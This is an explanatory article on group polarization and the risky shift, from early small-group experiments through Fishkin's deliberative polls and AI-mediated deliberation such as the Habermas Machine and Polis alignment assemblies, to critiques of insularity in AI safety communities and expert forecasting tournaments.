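# Group polarization and risky shift in AI communities, AI labs and groups of AI agents

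## Experiments on human groups: how discussion shifts opinions and risk-taking

Group polarization means that people who discuss a question together tend to move, on average, further towards the side they already favoured. For example, people mildly in favour of gun control tend to support it more strongly after discussing it with one another. Psychologists first observed the effect in the early 1960s, in decisions about risk. They called it the risky shift because the groups they studied took bigger risks than their members would have taken alone. Later experiments found that some groups became more cautious, and that groups also shifted on questions that involved no risk.

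The usual examples of group polarization are juries, party committees and political movements. More recently, people have asked whether it also happens in online communities that discuss the dangers of AI, in companies that build AI, and in groups of AI programs that exchange messages before they answer. Most of the theory comes from experiments on small groups of people, many of them students.

### The engineer's dilemma

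In his MIT master's thesis, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, Stoner (1961) found that groups made riskier decisions than individuals. Most people at the time expected committees to compromise and so avoid risk. Stoner used "choice dilemmas", short stories in which someone must choose between a safe option and a risky one with a better reward.

The best-known item, reprinted in Furnham's *Group polarisation and risky decisions*, concerns an engineer with a spouse and one child. He has a job for life, with a modest salary and a good pension. A small new company offers him a job that would pay more from the start and might bring a share in the ownership if the company survives. The reader advises him by ticking the lowest chance of the company proving sound at which he should accept: 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 in 10, or never. A lower number means more willingness to take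 risks. If four people each tick 3 in 10 alone and then agree on 1 in 10 as a group, they have made a risky shift.

Stoner's subjects were male graduate students of industrial management. They first answered twelve such problems privately, then met in groups and had to reach a unanimous answer to each. Afterwards they gave their private answers again, knowing that these could differ from the group's. The legal scholar Sunstein (1999) reports in *The Law of Group Polarization* that twelve of the thirteen groups moved towards risk. Of the private judgments, 39% became riskier, 16% became more cautious and 45% did not change. So the average shift towards risk persisted after the subjects no longer had to agree, although most individual judgments did not become riskier.

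### Sharing the blame

Bem, Kogan and Wallach (1962) soon found the same thing in *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking*, which also used twelve everyday dilemmas. Groups of men and groups of women both chose more riskily than their members had on average. The psychologists suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member feels less answerable for a bad outcome because the decision belongs to everyone.

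Dilemmas about hypothetical engineers are a poor test of that idea, because nobody suffers if the company fails. The same three psychologists therefore ran a second experiment with money, reported in *Diffusion of Responsibility and Level of Risk Taking in Groups* (Wallach, Kogan and Bem, 1963). In it, 336 undergraduates chose how hard a question they wanted to attempt from old college entrance examinations. A right answer paid 17 cents on a question that 10% of a national sample had failed, and $1.50 on one that 90% had failed. The expected prize for an average student was about 15 cents at every level, so choosing a harder question meant taking more risk for the same expected prize. Everyone chose alone for the first five questions. For the next five, the experimenters varied who made the choice and who bore the consequences.

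Men who continued to choose alone raised the difficulty by 2.4 percentage points. Men who had to agree on a level in groups of three, but then each answered for himself, raised it by 5.6 points. Other men chose alone, knowing that a spinner would pick one of three to answer for them all, with everyone's prize at stake. They lowered the difficulty by 1.6 points, which suggests that responsibility for others, on its own, made people more careful. But when three men chose the level together and one then answered for all of them, they shifted strongly towards risk, most of all when the group named its own representative. Wallach and colleagues concluded that a man who fails on the group's behalf can take comfort in the fact that the group chose the risk.

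This is decent evidence that shared decisions make people less cautious, but it doesn't isolate blame as the reason. The men who chose together also heard one another's arguments and learned one another's preferences, and either could have changed their choices. The women shifted clearly only where the group named its representative. The experimenters explained this afterward by supposing that money and achievement mattered less to them. Runyan's master's thesis, *The Group Risky Shift Effect as a Function of Affective Bonds*, offers some further support. Across 48 groups, it found more risk-taking when a group's decision was only advisory than when it was binding, as expected if feeling less responsible encourages risk. Groups of friends also took more risk than groups of strangers.

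A bigger problem for the diffusion of responsibility theory was that some dilemmas reliably made groups more cautious, such as whether to marry and whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. Sharing the blame should make a risk easier to bear on every item. Researchers who went back to Stoner's data found that groups had shifted most on items where members already leaned strongly towards risk, and hardly at all on items that started near the middle. Diffusion of responsibility doesn't explain why the starting point should matter. In an experiment by Teger and Pruitt, people who only learned what the others had chosen, with no discussion, still shifted about half as far as people who talked. Diffusion may well add to a shift towards risk, but it can't be the general cause.

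### From risk to attitudes

In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni ran a similar experiment that did not involve risk. They asked French secondary-school students for their attitudes to President de Gaulle and to Americans, had them discuss the statements in small groups until they agreed, and then asked for their private views again. The students' mildly favourable view of de Gaulle became more favourable, and their mildly unfavourable view of Americans became more unfavourable. The risky shift now looked like one case of a wider effect, which Moscovici and Zavalloni called "polarization".

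They also thought that polarization depended on people caring about the subject. EBSCO, a publisher of reference articles, contrasts their work on this point with Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people matched the lengths of lines, a task they had no stake in, and often gave in to a majority that was plainly wrong. But involvement can't be strictly necessary, because other experimenters have found polarization on dry factual questions, such as how far below sea level Sodom lay.

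### Two explanations that survived

The first explanation, persuasive arguments, treats discussion as an exchange of reasons. Suppose five people are weighing a proposal. They all know the same argument for it and the same argument against it, and each also knows one argument for it that the others haven't heard. Before the discussion, each person knows two arguments for the proposal and one against. Once everyone has shared their arguments, each knows six for and still only one against. All five are now more convinced, even though nobody pressured or flattered them.

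This shift can be reasonable. Suppose the odds start even and each sound argument doubles the odds on its own side. A member alone should reach two to one, or about 67%. After the discussion, with six arguments for and one against, the member should reach 32 to one, or about 97%. This calculation is right if the five private arguments are separate pieces of evidence and the arguments in the room are a fair sample of all the arguments. It fails if the five are versions of a single consideration, because the group then counts it five times. It also fails if the five members met because they already liked the proposal. Five opponents could then have collected six arguments against and one for, and would be just as sure of the opposite. A member who knows how the group formed should allow for what absent people would have said. Sunstein similarly holds that people who respond to the arguments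 they hear are behaving rationally, but that the process can still lead them into error.

Real groups may do worse than the example, because members don't always say what they know. In one study that Sunstein describes, groups of three chose among three candidates for a marketing job, and each member had only part of the information from the candidates' résumés. One candidate was clearly the best match, yet almost no group picked that person. Members shared favorable information about the front-runner and unfavorable information about the rivals, and withheld the rest. This bias was about twice as large in groups that met online.

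The second explanation is social comparison. People like to think they are a little bolder or more committed than average, in whichever direction their group admires. Before the discussion they assume they are. When they hear the others and discover they are only typical, they shift further in that direction to get ahead of the average again. This differs from conformity, which would draw everyone towards the middle of the group and leave the average about where it was. Teger and Pruitt found a shift even without discussion, which fits this explanation well because their subjects heard no arguments. The result isn't decisive, because other people's choices are also evidence about what is sensible.

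Psychologists disagreed for much of the 1970s about which explanation was right. Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur concluded from several of their studies that arguments alone were enough to cause the shift. Sanders and Baron objected in 1977 that comparison supplies the motive to shift and that arguments make the shift easier. Burnstein and Vinokur replied in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis, which pooled 21 published articles, largely ended the dispute. Isenberg concluded that both processes operate, usually together, and that persuasive arguments tend to have the larger effect.

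Two later findings complicate this consensus. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members spoke about an issue and how often they heard others speak about it. Repeating one's own view was enough to make it more extreme, and the effect was stronger in groups whose members reused one another's arguments. Some of what looks like influence from other people may therefore be the effect of repeating one's own view. Russell Spears and colleagues had students discuss political questions by computer, either in separate rooms or face to face in one office, and told some of them that they were taking part as members of a group. Polarization was greatest among students who could not see one another and had been reminded of their common membership, which is roughly the situation on many internet forums.

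### Sunstein's law and the enclave

Sunstein brought this work into law and political theory. His "law" is that deliberation predictably moves a group towards a more extreme point in the direction its members already leaned. He means this as a statistical regularity with exceptions. A group may not shift if its majority argues badly, and it may move the other way if a dissenter argues well. Views that people have thought about for a long time shift little. On questions of fact, groups tend to move towards the view of a member who knows the answer.

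Sunstein's own research on juries found an odder exception to the law of group polarization. When mock jurors rated how severely to punish a company on a fixed scale, lenient juries became more lenient and severe ones more severe, as the law predicts. When they set damages in dollars, the awards went up after discussion even where the jurors had started low. Sunstein and his co-authors attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry" that makes it easier to argue for a larger award against a corporate defendant than for a smaller one. Discussion can therefore move a group toward the side that is easier to argue for, whichever way the group leaned at first.

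Sunstein's evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. On the federal appeals court in Washington, when a panel's majority was likely to be hostile to a government agency, the panel upheld the agency's reading of the law 62% of the time if its judges came from both parties, and only 33% of the time if all were appointees of one party. That fits the law of group polarization, but nobody recorded the judges' opinions before they conferred, and a lone judge from the other party might restrain a panel by threatening to dissent. Sunstein also supposed that a group that meets month after month should shift repeatedly, but admitted that he knew of no study of this.

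In later essays, Sunstein used the term enclave deliberation for discussion among like-minded people who hear few opposing views. Such groups can become more extreme because most of the arguments they hear favor one side, members admire positions on that side, and those who dislike the trend leave, which makes the remaining group more extreme still. But Sunstein also defends enclaves, because people of low status often say little in mixed groups and get little attention when they do speak. A separate discussion lets them develop arguments that the wider public would otherwise never hear. He thinks group polarization probably helped the movement against slavery. To limit the dangers, he recommends keeping enclaves in contact with competing views, and he notes that James Fishkin's moderated groups, which receive balanced written materials, do not systematically polarize.

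His 2009 book *Going to Extremes* puts more emphasis on confidence. People who are unsure about a question tend to hold moderate views on it, and when others agree with them, they become more confident and so more extreme. Heath and Gonzalez had already found in the 1990s that discussing a decision made people more confident in it without making the decision better. The book also applies the argument to terrorism and to failures inside governments, mostly through historical cases that illustrate the theory more than they test it.

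### The Colorado experiment

Sunstein ran the experiment closest to his argument with David Schkade and Reid Hastie, and they published it in 2007 as *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* They recruited 63 people in Colorado, liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs, and screened them so that the members of each of the ten groups would hold broadly similar views. Participants first privately recorded their opinions on affirmative action, civil unions for same-sex couples, and an international treaty on global warming, using a scale from 1 to 10. They then discussed each issue in their groups for 15 minutes, trying to reach a common verdict, and privately recorded their opinions again.

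Ten groups each discussed three issues, and in 26 of the 30 discussions the average opinion moved further in the direction the group already leaned. Private opinions within each group also tended to become more alike, with the median spread falling from 1.17 points to 0.69. Since the liberal groups mostly moved left and the conservative groups mostly moved right, opinions in the two cities ended further apart.

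The result is striking for so short a conversation, but the design limits what one can infer from it. The researchers put together enclaves of like-minded people, so the experiment doesn't show what a mixed group would have done. The instruction to seek consensus probably accounts for some of the convergence. Participants got no briefing and had only the arguments they brought with them. There was also no control group of people who thought about the issues alone for 15 minutes, or who just answered the questions twice. Random error in the first answers is an unlikely explanation, since it would, if anything, have pulled the second answers back towards the middle, but private reflection is harder to rule out.

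### Measuring a shift

Different experiments use different scales, and a common measure makes them easier to compare. Convert each opinion to a scale from 0 to 1, take the group's mean before and after discussion, and define

P = (mean after − mean before) × S

where S is +1 if the group starts above the midpoint of 0.5 and −1 if it starts below. A positive P is group polarization, and a negative P means that the group moved back towards the middle or across it.

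On global warming, the Colorado Springs participants, taken together, moved from 5.13 to 2.97 on the 1 to 10 scale. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 9 converts these scores to 0.46 and 0.22, a change of −0.24. Because the starting point is below the midpoint, P is about 0.24, nearly a quarter of the whole scale.

The example also shows a weakness of P. These people started only just below the midpoint, so the sign of P depends on a small difference. A group that began at 6 and ended at 3 would have a negative P, even though it moved in the same direction as the other groups. The midpoint is also a convention, and people may not feel neutral there. Groups that start near an end of the scale have little room to move further toward it, which keeps their P low.

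P does not measure whether members came to agree. Suppose three people start at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. If all three finish at 0.7, P is zero because the group is no more extreme, but the spread has vanished. This loss of spread is called homogenization. If they finish at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, P is 0.1 and they disagree as much as before. The Colorado groups became both more extreme and more uniform, which makes the two effects easy to confuse.

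Partisan polarization, by contrast, concerns the distance between two camps. If liberals and conservatives talk in separate rooms and each side becomes more extreme, P is positive in both rooms and the gap between the camps grows. If they talk in the same room, P can be positive while the gap shrinks. In *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, Vinokur and Burnstein ran two experiments with 455 undergraduates, in groups made up of two opposed subgroups. The social comparison explanation implied that the subgroups would move apart, while the persuasive arguments explanation implied that they would move together, since each side would hear reasons new to it. The subgroups moved much closer together. The groups as a whole also moved slightly further towards the side they had favoured on average, so a small group polarization and a large partisan depolarization occurred in the same conversations.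 The gap closed most on obscure questions of fact, such as the American population in 1900, and least on familiar public controversies such as capital punishment, where both sides had presumably heard the arguments before.

The original effect is less certain than its fame suggests. Researchers replicated the risky shift many times in the 1960s, but mostly with students and hypothetical dilemmas. Economists have since studied group choices using clearly stated lotteries, and they tend to find that choices move towards those of the middle member. In *Risky Investment Decisions* (2011), people revised their own investments after seeing what others in their group were investing. When the median choice was binding on everyone, low investors invested more and high investors invested less, so their choices became more homogeneous. In *How individual preferences get aggregated in groups* (2013),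 Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak let groups deliberate freely about lotteries and about returning gifts, and the median member significantly influenced both kinds of decision. Neither experiment repeats Stoner's procedure, so neither counts as a failed replication. Taylor and MacDonald (2002) came closer to a failed replication when they studied computer discussions in a realistic setting over two weeks and found less polarization than the laboratory work had led them to expect.

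## Moderated deliberation with balanced information and AI mediators

The Colorado groups contained only like-minded people, who relied on the arguments they already knew and tried to agree on a verdict. Since the 1990s James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, has run discussions that reverse each of those conditions, usually with different results.

### The parts of a deliberative poll

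Fishkin calls his method a deliberative poll. A random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, then receives a briefing document with arguments for and against each proposal. Advisers with opposing views check the document for balance. The organisers assign people at random to small groups, where a moderator covers the arguments on both sides without hinting at a view. Each group also agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Afterwards everyone answers the same questionnaire again, confidentially. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires but doesn't attend the event. Nobody votes on the proposals, even by a show of hands, and the groups don't have to reach a decision.

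*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) argues that this design should weaken both usual causes of group polarization. The briefing and the experts supply arguments that a group might otherwise lack, and confidential answers give members less reason to impress one another. *Deliberative Trouble?* (Sunstein, 2000) likewise attributes the lack of systematic polarization in Fishkin's groups to their distinctive setting.

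Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, tested this on 21 deliberative polls, mostly in the United States and Britain, with 5,736 people in 372 small groups. Counting each group's discussion of each issue separately gave 2,601 cases. The measure P was positive in only 45.4% of them, and its average was −0.022. A group of 20 would shift by about that much if four or five members each moved a tenth of the scale back towards the middle. Members became more alike in 59.5% of cases, but again only slightly.

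The average participant's opinion moved by about a fifth of the scale, but much of the movement cancelled out. The slight moderation may come partly from random error in the first answers, which lowers P.

The polls also differ from the Colorado experiment in several ways, so they can't show which difference matters. Luskin and colleagues credit the absence of a group decision, the ban on public statements of preference, and the random sampling and assignment, but acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence on the effect of each. They expect everyday conversation among like-minded people to polarize them, so they disagree with Sunstein less than their title suggests.

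### America in One Room

The best-known deliberative poll, America in One Room, took place in Dallas in September 2019. Over a long weekend, 523 registered voters discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, while 844 others served as a control group. The parties were extremely divided on 26 of the proposals, meaning that at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of a scale from 0 to 10, at least 15% of Republicans had chosen the other, and most of the others in each party who had a view leaned toward their party's end.

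In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) report that the party averages moved significantly closer on 20 of those 26 proposals. The control group hardly changed. Republican support for reducing the number of refugees allowed to resettle in the United States fell from 7.05 to 4.72, and Democratic support fell from 3.30 to 2.39. The gap shrank from 3.75 points to 2.33, even though the Democrats moved further towards the side they already favoured. On the Green New Deal, the gap grew slightly because Republican support fell by more than Democratic support.

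Participants moved left on average in four of the five areas and right on the economy, where many Democrats gave up their support for the most ambitious redistributive proposals. Some of the largest individual changes should be interpreted more cautiously. Republicans who had started at 10 on the refugee proposal ended at an average of 6.49, but people who start at 10 can only move down, so a repeat survey would probably show some decline even without discussion.

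The changes in policy views had largely reversed by July 2020, ten months later, and no clear change remained once the researchers accounted for shifts in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues reply that a deliberative poll is meant to record what people think while the arguments are fresh, and that memories naturally fade when people return to their usual friends and news.

Shortly before the 2020 election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among the participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. The researchers attribute this difference to a lasting rise in political engagement. That may be right, but the difference is very large for one weekend to have caused, especially since the changes in policy views had faded. People who agree to spend a weekend in Dallas may also differ from people who only answer surveys, in ways that statistical adjustments miss.

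### An automated moderator and the climate trial

Flying hundreds of people to a hotel is expensive, so Stanford built an online platform that moderates video discussions among about ten people. It keeps a queue of speakers, limits each turn to 45 seconds, prompts people who haven't spoken and intervenes when someone is uncivil. It leaves the members to decide when a topic is finished, by polling them on whether they have covered the arguments and are ready to move on. Participants have rated the platform at least as highly as human moderators, although the two sets of ratings come from separate events.

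In September 2021, 962 Americans used the platform to discuss climate and energy policy in 104 groups. A control group of 661 only answered the questionnaires. The participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, and the organisers reported that the parties had depolarized. Republicans came to support many measures they had opposed, and Democrats became more supportive of a new generation of nuclear power plants.

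The parties did move closer, but almost all the changes were towards more climate action, which most of the sample already favoured. In Persuasion's *Is the Climate Crisis Just Too Hot for Us to Handle?*, Fishkin and Larry Diamond report that the share of Republicans who agreed that human activity is causing temperatures to rise grew from 35% to 54%. Democrats started at 92% and, according to Tyson and Mendonca (2021), ended at 94%, so the gap between the parties fell from 57 points to 40. Agreement in the whole sample rose from 67% to 76%, which means the sample showed group polarization even though partisan polarization fell.

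If we treat those percentages as positions on a scale from 0 to 1, P is 0.09. This is only roughly comparable to the figures from Luskin and colleagues, who measured average opinions within each small group. But random assignment should have given most of the 104 groups a majority that already accepted human-caused warming, so many of them probably polarized on this question too.

Learning could explain this shift without any distortion of judgment. Participants' scores on a knowledge test rose from 62% to 78%, and people who learn more about a question should move towards the side that the evidence supports, wherever they started. Republicans moved against their own initial majority, which fits the persuasive arguments explanation better than the idea that they were trying to look like better Republicans. But a bias in the briefing or the expert panels could have had the same effect, and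 the study can't rule this out because its control group received neither. In the Stanford Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room Climate and Energy*, the organisers told a webinar audience that people drift back to their old opinions "to some degree" afterwards.

### Deliberations about AI

Stanford has used the same platform to consult the public about AI. In October 2023, with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team, it convened 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how AI chatbots should behave. Another 1,108 people formed the control groups. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, found that the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in every country:

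| Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |

In Brazil, Germany and Spain, this was a move further towards the majority view. The American sample made the same move as the German one but started just below half, so its shift would count as negative under P. People who had used chatbots and people who hadn't also tended to move closer together on the policy proposals.

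It's unclear how much of the optimism came from discussion. The share of participants who had ever used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 7 to 12 points over the same period, so some may have become more optimistic because they tried one and liked it. Even as optimism grew, agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States.

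*A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's October 2025 discussions of proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about matters such as jobs, health care and housing. The participants were 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The Colorado sample is so small that only large changes of opinion could be distinguished from chance.

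A month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf. Cohere, Meta, Microsoft and other companies took part in the project. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial uses. They were more open to those uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. A single scale from support to opposition could easily miss this conditional position.

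### The Habermas Machine

Stanford's platform manages a conversation but leaves the arguments to the participants. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave AI a larger role. Their system, the Habermas Machine, writes statements that a group might endorse. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), describe a procedure that takes about 15 minutes per question:

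1. About five participants each write a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many candidate group statements from those opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates.
4. The system uses the predicted rankings to hold a simulated election, with a voting rule that stops near-identical candidates from splitting the vote.
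5. Participants rank the leading statements themselves and write private critiques of the winner.
6. The system drafts revised statements that take account of the critiques. Participants rank these, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The participants never talk to one another. In three sets of trials, they preferred the revised statement about two-thirds of the time.

To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to act as mediator. They paid mediators a bonus for writing statements that the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The system did modestly better than briefly trained amateurs, but the experiment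 doesn't show how it would compare with a professional mediator.

The study also measured group agreement as the difference between the percentages of members on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. This score rose by about eight points on average. In the first set of trials, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In a comparison experiment, participants read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and agreement did not change. That suggests the statements mattered, but reading four short paragraphs is very different from an ordinary discussion, in which people can answer one another.

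The index also doesn't separate compromise from a minority giving way. Measured agreement rises by 40 points if the one dissenter in a group of five changes sides, and stays the same if two people at opposite extremes both become more moderate but remain on their own sides. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%, and members' ratings shifted on average towards the majority's side. So the Habermas Machine seems to have caused some group polarization as well as agreement.

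The researchers estimated that the machine's first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, equal to the minority's average share of the group, and that its revised statements gave them 0.36. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements did not move further towards the majority. Minority members may have found it easier to accept the majority's position once a statement acknowledged their objections, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

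The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and the existing majorities for raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero also grew. But support rose from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, and from 42% to 57% for encouraging national pride. Both shifts crossed the midpoint, which Sunstein's law would not predict. Views on Brexit did not change.

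The main criticism is that producing a good statement isn't the same as deliberating well. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that private mediation loses non-verbal cues and the chance to build relationships. They respond to the related worry that agreement may not be desirable by saying that a statement can record several views, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their remaining disagreement.

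That is a reasonable defence of the statements, but it doesn't fully answer the worry, because participants' own positions also moved. The system also doesn't check facts, so a group that starts with bad information may end up agreeing on it. In a later essay, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025) write that AI mediation still needs empirical, technical and theoretical advances.

### Bridging and alignment assemblies

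Another approach is to look for agreement that already exists. Polis, an open-source program for large online consultations, lets participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They can't reply to one another. The program groups people who vote alike and can then rank statements by their support across those groups, a method known as bridging, instead of by total support.

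For each group, Polis calculates

(agree + 1) / (votes + 2)

and multiplies the results together. The added numbers have the same effect as one extra vote in favour and one against, which keeps a group with very few votes close to one half. Suppose there are two groups, of 198 and 98 voters, and everyone votes on two statements:

| Statement | Group of 198 | Group of 98 | Overall agreement | Score |
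|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 179 agree, giving 180/200 = 0.9 | 9 agree, giving 10/100 = 0.1 | 64% | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Y | 119 agree, giving 120/200 = 0.6 | 59 agree, giving 60/100 = 0.6 | 60% | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |

X would win an ordinary vote, but Y scores four times as high because both groups support it. The multiplication gives the smaller group as much influence as the larger one. It also tends to lower scores as the number of groups rises, so scores are only comparable within one consultation. A high score doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Bridging can draw attention to common ground between two camps while both keep growing more extreme on everything else.

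In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to let members of the public help write rules for a chatbot, in what the Project calls an alignment assembly. About 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Polis sorted the voters into two groups, which agreed on most statements. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution" and trained a model to follow it, a method they named Collective Constitutional AI. The resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and performed about as well on tests of language and mathematics. This was a research model, but in 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

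Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, used bridging to find points of consensus in large online dialogues. They had GPT-4 turn these into policy clauses, then revised the draft with experts and the public before a final vote. Between 75% and 81% of participants supported the resulting guidelines for AI. The process selects for broadly popular clauses, so high support is to be expected and doesn't show whether the dialogue changed anyone's opinion.

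## Observations of AI safety communities and decisions inside AI labs

Stoner and Fishkin both recorded participants' opinions before group discussion. Almost nobody has done this for AI safety communities or for the executives who decide whether to release a new model. Critics accuse both of group polarization, but mostly on indirect evidence.

### The charge against AI safety communities

The accusation usually concerns three overlapping communities. AI safety researchers try to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Rationalists gathered around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on how to think clearly, and many of them meet on a forum called LessWrong. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time, and many now see AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. Critics suspect that members have talked one another into extreme views about that threat.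 For this to be group polarization, four things must be true:

1. Members were like-minded at the start.
2. They talk mostly to one another.
3. Their views became more extreme through that talk.
4. Neither new evidence nor self-selection explains the change.

There is decent evidence that members are alike. In 2020 Zoe Cremer, an insider, criticised effective altruism for preferring "value-aligned" people, a term that its organisations often used but didn't clearly define. Members also tend to favour consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an act right or wrong. In surveys, 69% of effective altruists favoured it in 2014, 64% in 2017 and 81% in 2019, compared with 23% of philosophers. Members' views are unusually uniform, but this doesn't show that members converted one another. Different people may have answered each survey, and the movement may attract people who are already consequentialists.

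Cremer also suggested that members might defer to a few admired leaders and raise their own estimates of extreme events because other members have made extreme predictions. Some people had told her that they kept their criticisms private for fear of losing respect or funding. Defenders replied that it makes sense to give weight to the people who have studied extreme risks the most. That's reasonable if those people reached their estimates independently, but not if they all took them from the same leader. Cremer acknowledged that she was relying on sparse data and her own experience.

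The best description of how members of AI safety communities talk to one another comes from Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, presented their project as a study of AI safety's "epistemic culture", meaning how a community produces knowledge and decides what to believe. They examined online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions, and found that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might join a reading group, take career advice from its members, then publish research on the forum where those members discuss it. The study covers institutions and practices, so it can't show whether anyone's estimate of the danger rose as a result.

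Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes funding and social ties in AI safety. Coefficient Giving, which has roots in effective altruism and is Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to powerful AI. In the San Francisco Bay Area, safety researchers often have close friends and partners in the same office or at a leading AI company. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual academic venues. One answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

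### Small groups that went wrong

There is much less evidence that discussion made members' views more extreme. The most vivid examples are in Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025). Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people associated with small groups on the edges of the community. Perhaps half a dozen of these groups had developed very strange beliefs.

Researchers at Leverage Research lived together, dated one another and spent hours analysing one another's minds. They began using "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that might pass between people, and over time many came to think that the occult was a real way to manipulate the subconscious. At Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, the leader controlled which arguments people heard. If a follower objected to his behaviour, he would consult several others and send the one who agreed with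 him to talk to the objector.

These cases fit the persuasive arguments explanation fairly well, though group discussion doesn't fully explain them. The Zizians, a loose group linked to six violent deaths, had argued for years for an unusual theory that one should always escalate when threatened. But one man accused of a killing seems to have had little contact with the group beyond reading its leader's blog.

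These groups are also weak evidence about the wider community, which Brennan calls "remarkably functional". Brennan picked groups that were already notorious, and one interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only dysfunctional in more interesting ways. Several of the groups had also become isolated from the wider community. Leverage's researchers, for example, had trouble talking about their work at rationalist parties and went to fewer of them. Groups with practical outside goals, such as learning to program, tended to do well.

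### Forecasters who tried to persuade one another

The closest thing to a before-and-after test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts on threats to humanity, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants forecast individually and then discussed their reasons in teams, with prizes for persuasive arguments. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few of them changed their minds.

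The institute and Rose Hadshar report that, at the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also found that people who strongly believed in AI risk expected other participants' long-range forecasts to be higher than they were. This could be because they talk mainly to people who agree with them, although people in general tend to assume that others share their views.

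The format may have made persuasion harder. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from teammates who were mostly anonymous. Another commenter on the announcement said that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, so the experts who stayed may not be typical. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

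The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller and more intensive project. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, held video calls and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives these median estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, by 2100:

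| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The measure P is misleading here because it treats a 50% chance of catastrophe as neutral. Both groups started below 50%, so the fall in the concerned group's estimate gives a P of 0.05, which indicates polarization, even though the group moved towards the sceptics. The gap between the groups is more informative, and it shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9.

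The discussion may explain little of even that small depolarization. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk more attention after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' estimates changed too little to interpret. Ezra Karger, one of the institute's researchers, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that nobody yet knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so such numbers could be too high or too low.

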